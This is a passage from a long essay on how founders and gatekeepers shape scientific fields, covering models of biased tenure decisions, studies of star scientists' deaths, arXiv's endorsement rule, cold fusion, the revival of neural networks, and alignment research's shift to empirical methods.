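With the weak test, Better judges favour their own side by 28 percentage points and Worse judges favour theirs by 8. These preferences balance when two ninths of the judges (about 22%) hold the Better view. The Better view wins if its starting share is higher than this. If the share is lower, the Worse side gains tenure faster, which gives it more judges, and the Better view dies out. The founders' views therefore decide the outcome, even though both sides are equally biased.

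With the strong test, even Worse judges accept more Better candidates than Worse ones, so the Better view gains ground whatever its initial share. In general this happens when

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 57%, between the power of the weak test and that of the strong one. Below this power, the Better view needs a minimum initial share to survive. That share nears one half as the judges' ability to tell good work from bad approaches zero.

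But a strong test can't help a view that nobody in the field holds, since there are no candidates for it to favour. Even when some people hold the better view, it may spread very slowly. In the strong-test example, if each tenured scientist trains one student every five years, the ratio of Better to Worse scientists takes nearly 90 years to double while the Better view is rare.

Akerlof and Michaillat describe cases in which tests were weak for different reasons. For decades after 1543, few astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves, until Galileo's telescopes provided observations that were hard to explain with the old theory. In breast-cancer surgery, there was good evidence, but senior surgeons did not use it when deciding who could join them. In 1961, George Crile published figures showing that patients survived no better after radical mastectomy than after much less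 damaging operations. Surgeons still used the radical operation in 86% of surgical treatments in 1968, and trainees qualified by showing that they could perform it. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's findings in 1981.

These histories fit the model but are not a strict test of it. Akerlof and Michaillat did not estimate power or bias in any of them, and the surgeons may have persisted because they trusted their own experience more than statistics. The worse view was also already well established in each case, so the histories are evidence that such views can persist, but they provide little evidence about founders.

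### How shared conventions weaken the tests

The model treats the power of a science as fixed, but Duede and Evans give reasons to think that a field's growing conventions can reduce it. A field's first researchers often bring a method they developed for a particular problem. They try it on the most suitable cases first, and students learn by imitating their successes. Later researchers find it safer for their careers to work on familiar problems in the accepted way, and doing so becomes a sign that they belong to the field.

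Researchers who share methods, data and assumptions will also find it easier to repeat one another's results. If a result depends on a peculiarity of the method, colleagues who use the same method will reproduce the error and take it as confirmation. Replication in such a field is therefore a weaker test than its judges think, and under this condition homophily can protect a worse view.

Duede and Evans also suggest that founders' methods may fade if researchers use up the best cases first, because the accepted method then gradually produces less. They believe this happened with symbolic AI. Even then, they think early datasets and computer code can become a standard that discourages researchers from trying promising alternatives. Their account is mostly theoretical, and they don't say how long any of this takes.

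Contact with other disciplines may help a field replace a poor method. *Interdisciplinarity can aid the spread of better methods between scientific communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2022) presents a model in which reviewers prefer their own methods or can't tell good ones from bad. Either weakness can keep a poor method in use, but reviewers from another discipline can help a better one spread, as can researchers who copy successful colleagues in other disciplines.

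Their main example is a statistical method called magnitude-based inference, which two sports scientists introduced in 2006 and distributed as a spreadsheet. Hundreds of papers used it, though statisticians had criticised it for years as misleading. When its inventors submitted a defence of it to one journal, reviewers trained in statistics rejected the paper. The inventors then sent the paper to another journal, where reviewers from sports science accepted it. This is only one paper, but it illustrates how much acceptance can depend on who the reviewers are.

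### How quickly newcomers dilute the founders' method

Outsiders can also change a field by joining it. The following calculation is an invented illustration, with numbers that come from no real field.

Let s be the share of members who use the founders' method. The field grows by a fraction g each year, and for now nobody leaves or changes method. A fraction w of the newcomers copies the field's present mix. The rest come from an outside pool in which a share q uses the founders' method. Next year's share, s′, is

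s′ = (s + g[ws + (1 − w)q]) / (1 + g).

Subtracting q from both sides gives

s′ − q = (s − q) × (1 + gw)/(1 + g).

The gap between the field and the pool therefore shrinks by the same factor every year. Suppose a field has 200 members, of whom 80% use the founders' method, compared with 20% of the pool. With g = 0.25 and w = 0.5, the field gains 50 newcomers. Half of them copy the field, and 20 of those 25 use the founders' method. The other 25 come from the pool, and 5 of them use it. The method now has 185 users among 250 members, or 74%. The gap has fallen by a tenth, from 60 percentage points to 54.

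Half the gap closes in ln 2 ÷ ln[(1 + g)/(1 + gw)] years. The table gives this half-life for a fast-growing field and a slow-growing one.

| Fraction of newcomers who copy the field (w) | Half-life at 25% growth a year | Half-life at 5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never closes | never closes |
| 0.9 | 34 years | 145 years |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years | 29 years |
| 0 | 3.1 years | 14 years |

If all newcomers copy the field's existing mix of topics (w = 1), the founders' mix lasts forever, as it would in a version of Pólya's urn without randomness. If w, the share of newcomers who copy, is any lower, the founders' influence eventually fades, as in Friedman's urn. The speed depends greatly on w, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the influence last about five times as long.

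The 34-year figure is also based on a rather optimistic assumption about growth. A field that started with 50 members and grew by 25% a year would have nearly 100,000 after 34 years. Its growth would very probably slow long before then, which would also slow the dilution of the founders' method.

The founder effect in this example is the difference between s and q, as long as q represents what people would have chosen without the founders. If 80% of outsiders also prefer the founders' method, the field would have ended up using it anyway, however strict its gatekeeping.

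### When outsiders learn from the field

The outside pool may not stay independent of the field. A student like the one Ahmed and her colleagues imagined, who reads the field's forums and books before applying, may count as an outsider but already share the field's views.

Suppose the pool's share moves 2% of the way towards the field's each year. With g = 0.25 and w = 0.9, the field's share also moves 2% of the way towards the pool's each year, so they meet in the middle. If the field started at 80% and the pool at 20%, both end up at 50%, and half of the founders' original effect becomes permanent. With w = 0.5, the field's share moves 10% of the way each year while the pool's still moves 2%, so they meet at 30% and a sixth of the original effect remains.

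If the pool closes a fraction c of the gap each year and the field closes a fraction d, then c/(c + d) of the original effect remains.

This could mislead someone who compares a field with its surroundings. At w = 0.9, the gap between field and pool now halves in 17 years, compared with 34 when the pool did not change. The founders' influence seems to be fading twice as fast, although much of it is spreading to outsiders.

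The effect need not be permanent if outsiders have their own reasons to return to their original views. If the pool also drifts 5% of the way back to its starting point each year and w = 0.5, the founders' effect eventually disappears, but it takes about 33 years to shrink to a tenth of its original size, compared with 22 years if outsiders learned nothing from the field.

### What the models leave out

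Neither the recurrence nor Akerlof and Michaillat's model allows existing members to change their minds. If 5% of members reconsider each year and choose as the outside pool would, the half-life at g = 0.25 and w = 0.9 falls from 34 years to 11. At the same rate of reconsideration, half the gap closes in 17 years even when every newcomer copies the field.

Members may well reconsider more often than that, as the effective altruists who changed their main cause seem to have done. But many of them switched to causes that were growing within the movement, so they were not choosing as outsiders would. Switching can strengthen a founder effect if people mostly switch to what their colleagues already favour.

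*Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman and Wittenberg, 1993) simulated competing theories whose supporters could retire or defect. Whether a theory became dominant depended largely on conditions when it appeared and only weakly on how much it could explain. Among theories that survived the early stage, those that could explain more lasted longer. These results depend partly on the simulation's assumptions that solving problems raises scientists' confidence and that confidence makes them slower to notice failures.

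The effect of homophily, the tendency to favor similar people, also depends on which process it influences in a model. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, it influences tenure decisions and can determine which view wins. *Epistasis between cultural traits causes paradigm shifts in cultural evolution* simulates people copying ideas from one another. In those simulations, a tendency to copy similar people had no qualitative effect on shifts between paradigms.

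Retirement can either erase an early advantage or make it permanent, as two of Page's urn models show. In one, each added ball leaves after a fixed number of draws but the original red and blue balls stay, so either colour can always recover and only recent draws matter. In the other, the oldest ball leaves at each draw, including the original ones, so the urn eventually contains only one colour and the lost colour can't return. Retirement in a real field could have either effect, depending on whether anyone outside the field still practises the excluded method and can enter it.

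Outside shocks can change the rules. A new instrument may make a weak test strong, as the telescope did. Cheaper computing later made neural networks much easier to test. A large new donor could raise or lower the share of newcomers who copy the field.

To apply these models to a real field, a researcher would need to measure:

- the field's rates of growth and retirement;
- how often existing members change methods, and in which direction;
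- how common the founders' methods are among people who could have joined but whom the founders did not influence;
- what newcomers preferred before they joined, and what they work on afterwards;
- how judges from each camp rate the same work, compared with judges who have no stake in the result.

The first two are fairly easy to estimate from publication records, but the fraction of newcomers who copy the field is much harder to measure. A newcomer who uses the founders' method may have learned it after joining, been admitted because they already used it, or chosen it independently, and their publication list looks the same in each case. Researchers have the best chance of telling these apart when gatekeeping changes suddenly but the pool of potential newcomers does not, as may happen when a field's leading scientist dies.

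## Measurements of gatekeeping in other sciences

When a leading scientist dies in mid-career, the field's tools, funders and open problems stay much the same. Such deaths therefore come closer than anything in the history of cybernetics or AI to the comparison needed to test for a founder effect, which is between the same field with and without one of its leaders. Economists have used these deaths to study the life sciences. Other researchers have measured what happens when the rules for newcomers suddenly change, how closely students resemble their advisers, and how fixed a field's set of best-known papers becomes.

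### When a leading scientist dies

In 2003 the economists Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin left a talk by a famous scientist and made a bet. Azoulay thought such a scientist must raise the standard of everyone nearby, while Graff Zivin thought he probably took so much money and attention that little remained for others. They later wrote that they both seemed to have been right.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes and academy memberships. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

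The economists then defined each star's field, starting with every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, a position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm in the PubMed database used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the papers closest to it in subject, and each resulting set counted as one subfield. The economists did not define fields by collaborations or citations, because a death might change both. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers in his final five years, so he has 12 subfields. One of them consists of 72 papers related to a 1998 article on how yeast forms spores. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields between them.

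For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues used 31,142 subfields of 5,809 star scientists who did not die. Each subfield was defined by a paper that had to match a dead star's paper in journal, year, and approximate numbers of authors and citations. The two stars' ages could differ by at most five years. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had followed similar trends. The economists measured how output changed in the dead stars' subfields and subtracted the change in the matched subfields over the same period. They left out the stars' own papers because death would have ended that output anyway.

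After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and both changes kept growing for years. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though a rise that small could be due to chance. The subfields are tiny, so the 8.6% increase amounts to roughly one extra paper every three years in each.

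The extra papers were cited unusually often. The table covers papers by people who had never worked with the star, and sorts them by how their eventual citation counts compare with those of all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Eventual citations | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
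| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but used different sources. Papers citing nothing from the subfield increased by about 14%, while papers citing some of it did not increase. The newcomers therefore seem to have changed a subfield's ideas more than its questions, and they seldom overturned earlier findings. They also didn't publish more in total, since the new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

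### What had kept outsiders away

Few of the stars were in a position to block their rivals' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited a journal. Azoulay suggested in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) that outsiders stay away without anyone telling them to. A field with a star has more often settled which questions to ask and how to study them, so getting a hearing there looks difficult.

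Azoulay and colleagues looked for barriers by splitting the subfields into groups and comparing how much non-collaborators' publishing grew after a star's death. Every row after the first covers only the more highly cited stars.

| What they compared | Growth where it was low | Growth where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the star's work | +4% | +13% |
| Similarity of topic among the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
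| Tendency of its authors to form a clique | +14% | +7% |
| Number of editorials by the star's co-authors | +16% | +9% |
| Number of the star's co-authors on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |

Growth was greatest where the star had been most eminent, and smaller where the people left behind were close-knit or had power over money and journals. This suggests a star's colleagues can preserve some of the star's influence. But these are correlations, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The last figure comes from only about 9% of the subfields studied and is compatible with anything from a 23% fall to an 11% rise.

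Outsiders may also have arrived because the star's problems and grant money had become available. The number of NIH grants supporting non-collaborators' papers rose by about 12%. Neither deterrence nor the availability of problems and money requires anyone to decide who gets in, so the best measurement of how leaders affect entry shows little sign of gatekeeping by the leaders themselves.

The 452 scientists were leading figures in established subfields but had not necessarily founded them. A founder's students may already hold most of the jobs in the field, and the founder's death would then change less. The results also come from the life sciences, where most people work in small laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive shared equipment.

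Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) concluded in a working paper of the same name that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long." The published version is more cautious. The subfields that grew most had been losing momentum just before the star died, and a star's whole career may well have done more good than its last few years suggest.

### A new rule for newcomers

A rule change at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, lets researchers measure a deliberate act of gatekeeping. Previously, newcomers could post in most fields if they had an email address from a university or similar institution. After a surge of low-quality submissions, arXiv began requiring first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. The rule took effect in mathematics on 10 December 2025 and in all other fields on 21 January 2026.

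Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, counted how many people posted for the first time each week in 143 subject categories, from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. Allowing for differences between categories and times of year, Wang found that newcomers fell by about 13% relative to total submissions after the change. The table gives results for six fields, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from Wang's standard errors. The last column shows how many different co-authors the average researcher had before the change.

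| Field | Change in newcomers | 95% range | Average co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | −49% | −71% to −11% | 14.1 |
| Economics | −49% | −71% to −10% | 2.8 |
| Computer science | −21% | −29% to −14% | 13.9 |
| Statistics | −12% | −34% to +18% | 3.8 |
| Mathematics | −6% | −24% to +15% | 2.4 |
| Physics | −6% | −16% to +5% | 89.6 |

Wang concludes that the rule had the largest effect in fields where co-authorship is less common. A newcomer in a large physics collaboration probably works with someone who can endorse a paper, whereas an economist who writes alone may have to ask a stranger. This explanation is plausible, and across all 143 categories, the drop in newcomers was somewhat smaller where researchers had more co-authors.

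But the fields in the table don't fit the explanation well. Mathematicians have the fewest co-authors and lost few newcomers, while quantitative biologists have about as many co-authors as computer scientists but lost far more newcomers. Whether a newcomer's colleagues already use arXiv may matter more. Most mathematicians do, so a doctoral student's adviser can usually provide the endorsement. Many biologists and economists post their papers elsewhere, so newcomers to those fields may know fewer people who could endorse them and have less reason to seek an endorsement.

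The estimates also rest on only 12 weeks of data after the January change, and quantitative biology had 3.3 newcomers a day before it and 1.5 afterwards. Wang's separate comparison of the days around 21 January shows an immediate fall of 19% in physics, three times the figure in the table. Because total submissions include the newcomers' own papers, measuring newcomers against that total probably understates how far their numbers fell.

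Wang thinks many of the missing biologists went to bioRxiv, a similar server for biology that had not changed its rules. Submissions there rose from 178 to 202 a day, so a general decline in biological research is unlikely to explain their absence from arXiv. But arXiv lost fewer than two new biologists a day, who could account for only a small part of bioRxiv's increase, and Wang did not trace individual authors.

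The most serious gap is that Wang did not measure how good the missing papers would have been. arXiv introduced the rule to keep out bad papers, so if most of the missing ones were worthless, the rule worked. Wang also counted only people who had never posted on arXiv before, which leaves out established scientists moving into a new field. Such scientists brought the new ideas to the subfields of star scientists who had died.

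### Students who resemble their advisers

Once newcomers are in a field, their advisers may pass on the founders' tastes. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, tested this for one aspect of research style, the range of fields a scientist works in. They found that the number of fields a person has worked in grows roughly in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of papers and β varies from person to person. For Herbert Simon, who attended the Dartmouth workshop, β was 0.72, so his number of fields rose by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, β was 0.23, and the increase was only 17%.

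In a study of 87,840 scientists, Lin and colleagues found that a scientist's β tended to be similar to that of their main adviser. They conclude that advisers pass on their research style. But students who like moving between subjects may look for advisers who do the same, and those advisers may prefer such students. Advisers and students also usually share a discipline, and if some disciplines encourage wider exploration than others, two scientists in the same discipline would tend to be alike even if they had never met.

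Another of their results points to selection. Among 2.7 million scientists, people tended to have a β similar to that of their co-authors, whom they mostly choose. An adviser's later students resembled the adviser less, as did students with a wider gap in career age. Lin and colleagues think this is because advisers have less influence as their careers advance. But a well-known adviser may also attract a wider variety of applicants, which would produce the same pattern. Studying students who lost their adviser early, through a death or a move, would be a better test.

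The share of new scientists whose research ranged widely fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Whatever causes the resemblance therefore did not preserve the older style of research.

### Papers that stay at the top

The ranking of a field's most-cited papers can also become fixed without anyone protecting those papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured how closely each ranking matched the next year's. The typical correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, was 0.25 in fields that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields that published 100,000.

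In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received on average as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer. Chu and Evans suggest that people with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors cite famous papers to show where their own work belongs. Experienced researchers also cited famous papers, and the size of the field when they wrote a paper mattered much more than its size when they entered it.

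The main alternative to field size as an explanation is a field's age. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a young field may try various approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. They still find an effect of size after allowing for time, but can't rule out other causes. Some of the difference between small and large fields may also be statistical noise. The leading papers in a small field have fewer citations, so chance can reorder them more easily.

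If Chu and Evans are right, founders' papers can easily lose their place at the top while a field is small, but papers at the top when the field becomes very large are likely to stay there. Founders therefore have a good chance of lasting prominence if their field grows quickly, though later work has time to displace theirs while the field is still small.

### The case for gatekeeping in a young field

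None of these researchers measured gatekeeping in a field's first years, when it may do more good. Azoulay and colleagues suggest two possible benefits but have no data on either. Members of a new field could build on shared assumptions and methods without constantly defending them, much as the Ratio Club's members valued being able to speak freely. The prospect of controlling a field's direction might also encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one.

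Another argument, based on the work of Chu and Evans, is that keeping out weak papers could help good newcomers if a flood of papers prevents readers from noticing new ideas. Chu and Evans recommend a clearer hierarchy of journals, which would still be a form of gatekeeping but would favour novelty, because the most prestigious journals would give space to work that relies less on famous papers.

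All of this assumes that the gatekeepers can tell good work from bad. A young field may have the most to gain from shared methods but the least basis for choosing them, because nobody has had time to find out which ones work.

### Cold fusion

Cold fusion shows what gatekeepers can get right and how exclusion affects the people they reject. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by running a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. Within months, most physicists regarded the subject as disreputable.

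Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that the gatekeepers who rejected cold fusion were reckless even if they were right. The paper acknowledges that some of its three authors work in the field. They say that wrongly rejecting a cheap source of clean energy would do so much harm that scientists should have required little evidence to keep investigating it. In their view, the US Department of Energy's review panel asked whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion when it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it.

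They also argue that the early failures were not proper replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy the experiment. The two chemists reportedly said that only 10% to 20% of their electrodes produced excess heat, while a well-known test at MIT used one electrode. At that rate, a single electrode would fail 80% to 90% of the time even if the effect were real. A laboratory would need 14 to 29 electrodes for a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once.

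This is a good criticism of the MIT test, but the same unreliability makes cold fusion very hard to disprove. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the government panel, threatened to resign unless it softened its report. Even so, he wrote in the preamble that believers could dismiss any negative experiment "as merely not working for unknown reasons." The argument about stakes has a similar weakness, because anyone can promise enormous benefits. Gatekeepers also have to consider how likely a claim is to be true. The panel noted that fusion of this kind would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century.

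Later investigations mostly support the sceptics. In 2004 the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess cold fusion, and about a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred. Google later paid some 30 researchers to re-examine it. In 2019 they reported finding no evidence of the claimed effects, though they thought the original dismissal might have been premature because the necessary conditions were so hard to create. In 2021 the department's agency for high-risk energy research said that, after more than thirty years, the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand and no sound theory. The agency nevertheless provided about $10 million for eight projects to try to settle the question.

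The gatekeepers were therefore very probably right that Fleischmann and Pons had not found a practical source of energy. Their treatment of the people who kept working on cold fusion is harder to defend. The 1989 panel opposed a special programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, was much more hostile in 1990, when he asked whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

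In 1994 the physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides, described what happened after established scientists shut out cold fusion. Its researchers could hardly ever publish in refereed journals, so they missed the criticism that other scientists receive. They also felt under siege and seldom criticised one another, for fear of helping their opponents. Goodstein wrote that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. In 2008 Michael McKubre, a leading researcher in the field, complained that only one team had ever tried to copy the original experiment exactly. The field had too little gatekeeping on the inside, which gives some support to the idea that a young field needs gatekeepers of its own, although the hostility from outside had made it harder for anyone to take on the job.

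## When founding agendas gave way: neural networks and empirical alignment research

Cold fusion researchers never regained their place in physics after 1989. Neural-network researchers had lost most of their standing in American AI by about 1970, yet their methods dominate the field today. The alignment community has also changed its methods, but much faster: its founders mainly studied idealised agents mathematically, while most of its researchers now run experiments on trained models. These two reversals suggest what can end a founding group's influence over a research agenda, and how much of that influence can survive.

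### Where neural-network research survived

In the 1970s and early 1980s, symbolic researchers had almost undisputed control of AI's funding, graduate programmes, journals and conferences, according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). Many of those who kept working on neural networks had careers in other fields. David Rumelhart and James McClelland were psychologists, and small groups formed around them and around Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist, described a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a damaged one.

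Psychology and physics gave these people salaries, students and journals that AI's leaders did not control. In Page's urn models, a colour that has disappeared can return only if someone adds it from outside, as these two disciplines did for neural networks. The recovery was quick once it began. One observer, quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, wrote that in about five years the approach had grown from "an obscure cult claiming a few true believers" into a vigorous movement.

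Support from a few other institutions later kept the work going. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and from 2004 it funded a small programme on neural computation that he directed.

### The missing training rule

Widrow, Rosenblatt and the SRI group had no rule for calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation, which spread in 1986, is such a rule.

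It requires units whose output changes gradually with their input, at least over part of the range, so that a small change in a weight can slightly change the network's answer. Suppose an input x reaches a hidden unit through a weight w, and the hidden unit reaches the output unit through a weight v. The output is y, the correct answer is t, and the error is ½(y − t)². If w increases slightly, the error changes at the rate

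(y − t) × (slope of the output unit) × v × (slope of the hidden unit) × x.

Each slope is how fast that unit's output rises with its total input. For example, let x = 1, t = 0, y = 0.73 and v = 2, with slopes of 0.20 at the output unit and 0.25 at the hidden unit. The product is 0.073, so raising w by 0.1 would add about 0.007 to the error. The program therefore lowers w a little. It does the same calculation for every weight, then moves on to the next example.

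Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly at a threshold. Their slope was zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it was undefined, so he could not have used the formula to work out which way to change w.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023) traces the idea of backpropagation to Rosenblatt, though he lacked a clear mathematical version. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates its invention to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976. Some early versions came from people working on other problems, such as rounding errors in computation. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that the method let hidden units learn useful features. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) says that this result and Hopfield's work led many people who studied the mind to abandon the symbolic view.

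If gatekeeping delayed neural networks, it probably did so mainly in these years. The mathematics existed at least a decade before most neural-network researchers used it, and the 1986 demonstrations were small enough for the computers of the time. A larger research community would have been more likely to include someone who knew the earlier work and saw its use. But funded groups had failed to find a training rule in the 1960s, so it is hard to say how many years better funding would have saved.

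### Did hardware set the timing?

Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s and early 2000s, as many researchers turned to other statistical methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to analyse and often worked better on the data available. The founders of symbolic AI had little to do with this shift, so their authority can't fully explain why neural networks took so long to be widely adopted.

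Hooker attributes the slow adoption of neural networks to the computers available at the time. A "hardware lottery" occurs when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors (CPUs) do this slowly because they have to move the data to and from memory through a single channel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s.

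GPUs greatly reduced the hardware needed to train neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, according to Hooker, another group did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

The most influential result came in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs from a thousand categories. Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network trained on two GPUs. The correct label was missing from its top five labels for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the next-best entry. Every entry was scored on the same photographs in the same way, so a sceptic could not easily blame the judges. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a strong test like this lets a better method win even if most of the judges prefer another.

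Hooker's argument is convincing for this last stage. Neither side in AI decided when the games industry would produce powerful GPUs, and the networks improved on the same test as they got deeper. But the contest also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1990, so the field had lacked data as well as computing power.

The argument is weaker for the earlier decades, when researchers still lacked a training rule. Some of the unsuitable hardware and software also reflected what symbolic researchers wanted. By Hooker's account, most of the special-purpose machines built in the 1980s favoured logic programming in languages such as Prolog and Lisp. Until the mid-1990s, AI students had to master one or both of these languages, which were awkward for neural networks.

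McCarthy had designed Lisp, so a founder's choice later put a rival method at a disadvantage, though probably a minor one, because most neural-network researchers used languages such as C++. More generally, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence the hardware that companies build, partly by creating a market for it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different machines.

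Neural networks may now have the hardware advantage that symbolic AI once had. Hooker describes capsule networks, which are meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and other chips built for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry that chips made for transformers, the design behind most language models, could discourage work on alternatives. Earlier choices can limit later research in this way even if nobody rejects a rival's papers.

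### What remains of symbolic AI

Programs that plan routes, check mathematical proofs or search through moves in a game still use explicit symbols and rules, often together with neural networks. Researchers also still study whether networks can reliably combine familiar parts in new ways, as a person who understands "Ann saw Ben" also understands "Ben saw Ann." Defenders of the symbolic view raised this doubt in the 1980s.

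The Dartmouth group's name for the field has lasted better than the methods it favoured. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Jordan remarked that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology. In *Neurons Spike Back*, also published in 2018, Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières similarly described modern neural networks as a revival of the adaptive machines of the cybernetics era, made possible by much more data and computing power.

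Jordan's remark overstates the founders' defeat. The Dartmouth proposal had included neural networks. McCarthy disliked cybernetics partly because it concentrated on analog feedback. He thought AI should consist of programs that run on digital computers, as today's neural networks do. The leading American laboratories adopted a narrower agenda in the 1960s, and that was the agenda that faded.

### How alignment research changed its methods

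The early alignment community also had a founding agenda. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI described its research as looking for what people still couldn't solve even if the alignment problem were far simpler. The researchers wanted a general theory before anyone built a powerful AI, so they had little use for experiments on the systems of the time.

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. In *What just happened?* (2026), he dates a "partial paradigm shift" to around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. An early step was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic. But Ngo attributes most of the change in the community's thinking to Paul Christiano, who had been on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several agent-foundations papers.

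Christiano argued that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI. If prosaic AGI was likely, alignment researchers could start by working on existing machine-learning methods. By about 2018, he and others had proposed several kinds of scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. In one proposal, two AI systems debate and a person judges.

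Most of the engineering work that followed was on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the trainers adjust the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers first applied the method in toy environments, then to language models. OpenAI used it in InstructGPT, DeepMind in a chatbot called Sparrow, and Anthropic in the predecessor of Claude.

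### Dating the change

Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, collected alignment papers and forum posts and let an algorithm sort them. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had similar numbers, and a second program divided the articles into five groups. Kirchner and colleagues then named the groups after skimming the articles and looking at who had written most of them:

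- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment;
- alignment foundations;
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning what people want.

Most of the foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and a few people wrote a large share of it. It included most of the field's seminal work but was largely disconnected from research on agents and tools. This suggests that newer researchers more often started separate lines of work than extended the founders' theories.

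Article counts are a less reliable guide to when the field changed. Kirchner and colleagues explain in their summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, that their first collection missed many recent papers from outside the forum. They noticed because formal publications seemed to be falling. After they trained a program to find more papers, the expanded collection showed a rapid rise instead.

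The change is clearer in staff numbers. A September 2025 tally of organisations working on technical AI safety lists about 620 full-time staff, roughly twice the estimate for 2022. About half worked at organisations that mainly studied language models, the inner workings of models, or ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. Only 8, or about 1%, worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations. The tally puts foundations researchers at DeepMind or a university in other categories, and it misses many academics who don't call their work AI safety, so the true figure is probably higher, though still small.

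Growth alone could explain part of this. If foundations researchers were half the field in 2015, which is only a guess, and their number then stayed the same, their share would have fallen to about 7% by 2025, because the tally shows the field's staff growing by 21% a year. But the founders' method also lost people. The tally records MIRI's foundations research as ending in 2024 and lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation from that year. None of the 8 staff remaining in foundations research were at MIRI.

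The arguments for the new approach therefore came first, mostly between 2016 and 2018. According to the tally, staff numbers began growing rapidly around 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, its first very capable language model.

### Ngo's and Dai's explanations

Ngo thinks the community made a series of bad decisions. Its members had come to judge research by its likely effect on the world, and ambitious people can nearly always imagine a future in which the work they already want to do is useful. OpenAI researchers justified larger language models partly by saying that safety research needed them. John Schulman defended a project that let a model browse the web by suggesting that the model would be more honest if it could look things up. The project's code later went into ChatGPT.

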